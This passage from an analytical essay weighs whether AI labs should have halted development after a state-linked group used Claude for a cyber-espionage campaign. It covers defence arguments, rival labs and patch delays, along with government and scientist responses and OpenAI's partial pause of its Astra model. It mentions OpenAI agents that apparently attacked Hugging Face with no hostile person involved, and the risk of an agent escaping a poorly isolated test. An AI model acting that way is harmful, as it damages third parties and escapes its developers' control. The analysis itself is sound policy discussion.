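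But the pledge applied to safeguards required at a given capability level, and the 2025 policy set no such level for cyberattacks. Anthropic could also point out that its monitoring caught the group within two weeks. It responded by banning accounts, improving the classifiers that look for cyber misuse and prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. Nobody had shown in November 2025 that these measures would fail, though they may still have been too weak. In London the following April, the IDAIS scientists judged the safeguards then in use "far from adequate", according to Tsinghua University.

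### Whether a halt would have reduced the risk

GTG-1002 used a product that Anthropic was already selling, so stopping all training in November 2025 would not have kept other spies from using it. Banning accounts did more to counter that threat. A halt could have helped only later, by preventing companies from building new models.

Some of those models turned out to be dangerous. An industry-wide halt that lasted into the summer of 2026 would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models responsible came from further development. It would also have kept Claude Mythos Preview and its exploits from existing. But Mythos Preview and other new models also found flaws for defenders, and the same halt would have prevented that.

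#### The case for going on

In its report on the campaign, Anthropic asks why it should continue to develop and release models that can be misused on this scale. It answers that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

Attacking and defending software involve much of the same work. Someone looking for the missing length check in Courier, the imaginary file-transfer program, has to read the same code and try the same overlong names whether they want to steal files or write a patch. Claude found a way into one of GTG-1002's targets by scanning it, and the organisation's own staff could have run the same scan a month earlier and closed the hole.

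Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. They can read source code that attackers may not have, test without having to avoid detection, and ask the programmers what a function is supposed to do. One fix protects everyone who installs the update from every attacker who was relying on the flaw. AISLE found OpenSSL flaws that dated from 1998, which any capable attacker could have found during the more than 25 years since. Halting the models behind such searches would have prolonged that risk.

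AI can also help after a break-in. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to get through the enormous amount of data from the GTG-1002 case. Limiting such abilities can hinder defenders. When OpenAI later restricted Astra, it acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

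#### Rivals and open-weight models

According to the defence argument, a world with stronger models might be safer. A second argument is that a single company can't prevent that world anyway. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

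Suppose that Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest rival and halts alone for a year. Another company, which may take less care, then reaches the next level of capability up to four months later than Anthropic would have. That delay is useful if defenders use it well, but the other eight months of the halt achieve little.

Graham also argued that if China obtained enough advanced chips, its leading companies could train models with better cyber capabilities than American ones, and attacks from those models would be much harder to detect. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group's requests ran through Anthropic's systems. When a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't monitor its use or recall the model. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied exposed the hacker running it by making a mistake with a file server.

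These are good reasons to doubt that a halt by Anthropic alone would have helped much, but weaker reasons for building ever stronger models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while careless ones raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Every leading developer can also give the same excuse. If all of them find it convincing, none will stop, even if each would prefer that everyone did.

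Anthropic's position allows for a joint halt. Its 2026 policy includes commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In June 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems that build their own successors, but a slowdown for that reason would also delay new hacking abilities.

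Such an agreement would need verification. The Global Call's organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Training runs may be harder to inspect than weapons stockpiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says that the massive computing infrastructure behind advanced models makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce.

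#### Three objections to Anthropic's answer

If a model's usefulness in defence justifies building it, the justification grows with the danger. A model that could break into every bank could also help every bank find its weaknesses. As it stands, this argument would excuse any level of capability. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report doesn't specify how dangerous a model would have to be before the argument failed, and the table of capability thresholds in the company's February 2026 policy has no entry for cyberattacks.

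To avoid that result, Anthropic would need to add that defenders gain more from a given model than attackers do. This may be true of some models but not others, so it has to be tested for each one. OpenAI also believes that advanced models should help defenders, which is compatible with its framework's requirement that development halt at a certain level.

Anthropic's question also covered both developing and releasing models, and its answer supports development much better than release. Defenders need access to a strong model, but that doesn't require releasing it to everyone. Anthropic acted on this distinction in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

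A second objection is that finding flaws helps only if people fix them in time. Michael Coates, a former security chief who now invests in cybersecurity companies, told the House committee that many organisations had long known about their flaws but been slow to patch them. He cited Verizon's 2025 figures for network edge devices, which connect an organisation to the internet. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities, and the median fix took 32 days. For flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the median time to mass exploitation was 5 days.

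The two medians describe different sets of flaws, so the gap between them isn't exactly 27 days. It is still wide enough that finding flaws faster could make things worse for a while. Attackers can learn from each patch where a flaw was, and a hospital with two overworked technicians can't install fixes faster just because an AI lab has found more flaws. Coates expected hospitals, schools and small businesses to face attacks of a quality that criminals once couldn't afford to use on them.

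BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the scientific report of the same name, says it is uncertain whether AI will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. It argues that attackers are gaining faster for now, because a small group can start using an offensive tool almost immediately, while a defensive tool has to fit into a large organisation's systems and procedures.

This is the strongest objection to Anthropic's answer, but it supports delaying release more than halting training. Defenders can't patch flaws that nobody has found, and a new model may find them. The sensible order would be to build the model, give it to the maintainers of important software, wait until their users have had time to install the fixes, and only then sell it widely. Halting before the model is built would protect those users from new attackers but leave the old flaws in place.

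The third objection is that the people who make the defence argument profit from it, because their companies can sell protection that their own products have made more necessary. Graham's written testimony described Anthropic as the fourth-most valuable private company in the world, with a reported valuation of $183 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, put the valuation at almost $1 trillion the following June, as the company prepared to go public. Graham also said that Anthropic had supplied models to many of the largest cybersecurity companies. OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026).

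Some support for using AI in defence comes from groups with less to gain than AI companies. OpenSSL's developers have accepted AI-found flaw reports and AI-generated fixes for their code, and government security agencies recommend using AI for defence. Neither group has endorsed the claim that companies must keep building stronger models.

The fifth premise is therefore weak for a halt by Anthropic alone, which would have gained a few months at most and left Claude on sale. A halt by all the leading developers had a much better chance of reducing the risk, particularly if defenders had used the time to clear their backlog of known flaws. But nobody in 2025 could have ordered one, and it is still a matter of judgment whether its benefits would have outweighed the flaws it left undiscovered.

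### What governments and scientists asked for

Washington's first public response came on 26 November 2025, when the House Committee on Homeland Security invited Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify at a hearing on 17 December. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* quotes Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, warning that a mistake "changes everything forever." But he also told the hearing, "This is not about slowing innovation."

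None of the six members who gave or submitted opening statements proposed slowing or stopping AI development. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, wanted a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. He also attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, complained that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year.

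Graham asked for rapid government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and investment in tools for defenders. He also supported limits on China's access to chips. He presented AI development as a race the United States had to win, and to someone who sees it that way, an American halt looks like a concession to the government behind the attack.

Other governments also focused on measuring the problem. In June 2026 the UK and Australia agreed that their AI security institutes would jointly track the most advanced systems, including their use in cyberattacks, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026). The US export-control order against Anthropic that month went further but did not halt AI development. In August, Axios reported that the administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release,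 and that companies that had seen the draft did not know how long a review would take.

Two prominent warnings in 2026 came from people who don't sell AI models. The IDAIS scientists who met in London in April predicted that unskilled attackers would soon gain some state-level abilities, and thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to set the thresholds, so that these wouldn't depend on voluntary promises.

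The delays need not be permanent. The scientists wanted them so that defenders would have time to assess the risks and repair vulnerable systems, especially before the release of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are public. They also called for early access for vetted defenders, identity checks for users of the most capable models, and spending to replace old systems.

The London statement does not call for a stop to developing such models. In Beijing two years earlier, IDAIS had wanted regulation to prevent the development of systems that could carry out seriously harmful attacks by themselves. The scientists didn't withdraw that red line in London, and they described their new measures as necessary but not sufficient. But their immediate proposals assumed the existence of dangerous models and dealt with who should get them and when. The scientists were also concerned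 mainly with criminals and other non-state groups, rather than state-sponsored campaigns like GTG-1002's.

The second warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), came on 22 June from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence within months. They told company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it.

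The agencies conceded that none of this advice was new. Like IDAIS, they didn't mention stopping or slowing AI development, but their omission is less surprising because they were addressing the organisations that attackers target and have no general authority over AI laboratories. Their statement supports Anthropic's view that defenders need AI. It also supports the patching objection, since the agencies would have had little need to urge faster updates if organisations were already installing them in time.

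### What differed in the Astra case

When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, most of the conditions for a halt that had been missing in the GTG-1002 case were present. OpenAI was applying the Critical threshold from its own framework to its own model. It based its finding on internal tests and expert assessments, so it didn't have to reconstruct an attack from partial records or ask victims what they had lost. The framework prescribed a halt at that level, although OpenAI halted only part of the work.

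The fifth premise was also easier to defend, because much of the danger came from inside the company. GTG-1002 was an outside group misusing a finished product, and a developer can deal with such users through bans and filters. OpenAI also had to guard against malicious users of Astra, but it was equally concerned that the model might take harmful actions by itself, including during training. An agent that escapes from a poorly isolated test can do damage before the company has any customers for it.

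The rivals argument is weak against that kind of risk. If OpenAI's test environment is insecure, pausing work there prevents an accident at OpenAI, whatever Google or a Chinese laboratory does. The defence argument is also weaker, since defenders can keep using older models during a short delay to make an unreleased one safer.

OpenAI also had a recent accident to learn from, the Hugging Face break-in, which it named alongside the Astra tests as one of the two developments behind its concern. In November 2025, Anthropic could attribute the misuse of its model to hostile people. By August 2026, OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company with no hostile person involved, and OpenAI had paused some training for that reason before the Astra finding.

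OpenAI could also bear the pause, because it didn't have to abandon Astra or wait for its competitors to agree to anything. It resumed work as the new controls came into place and could still sell the model to defenders.

As in 2025, the developer made the decisions itself. OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and, 25 days later, that the safeguards were good enough. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.
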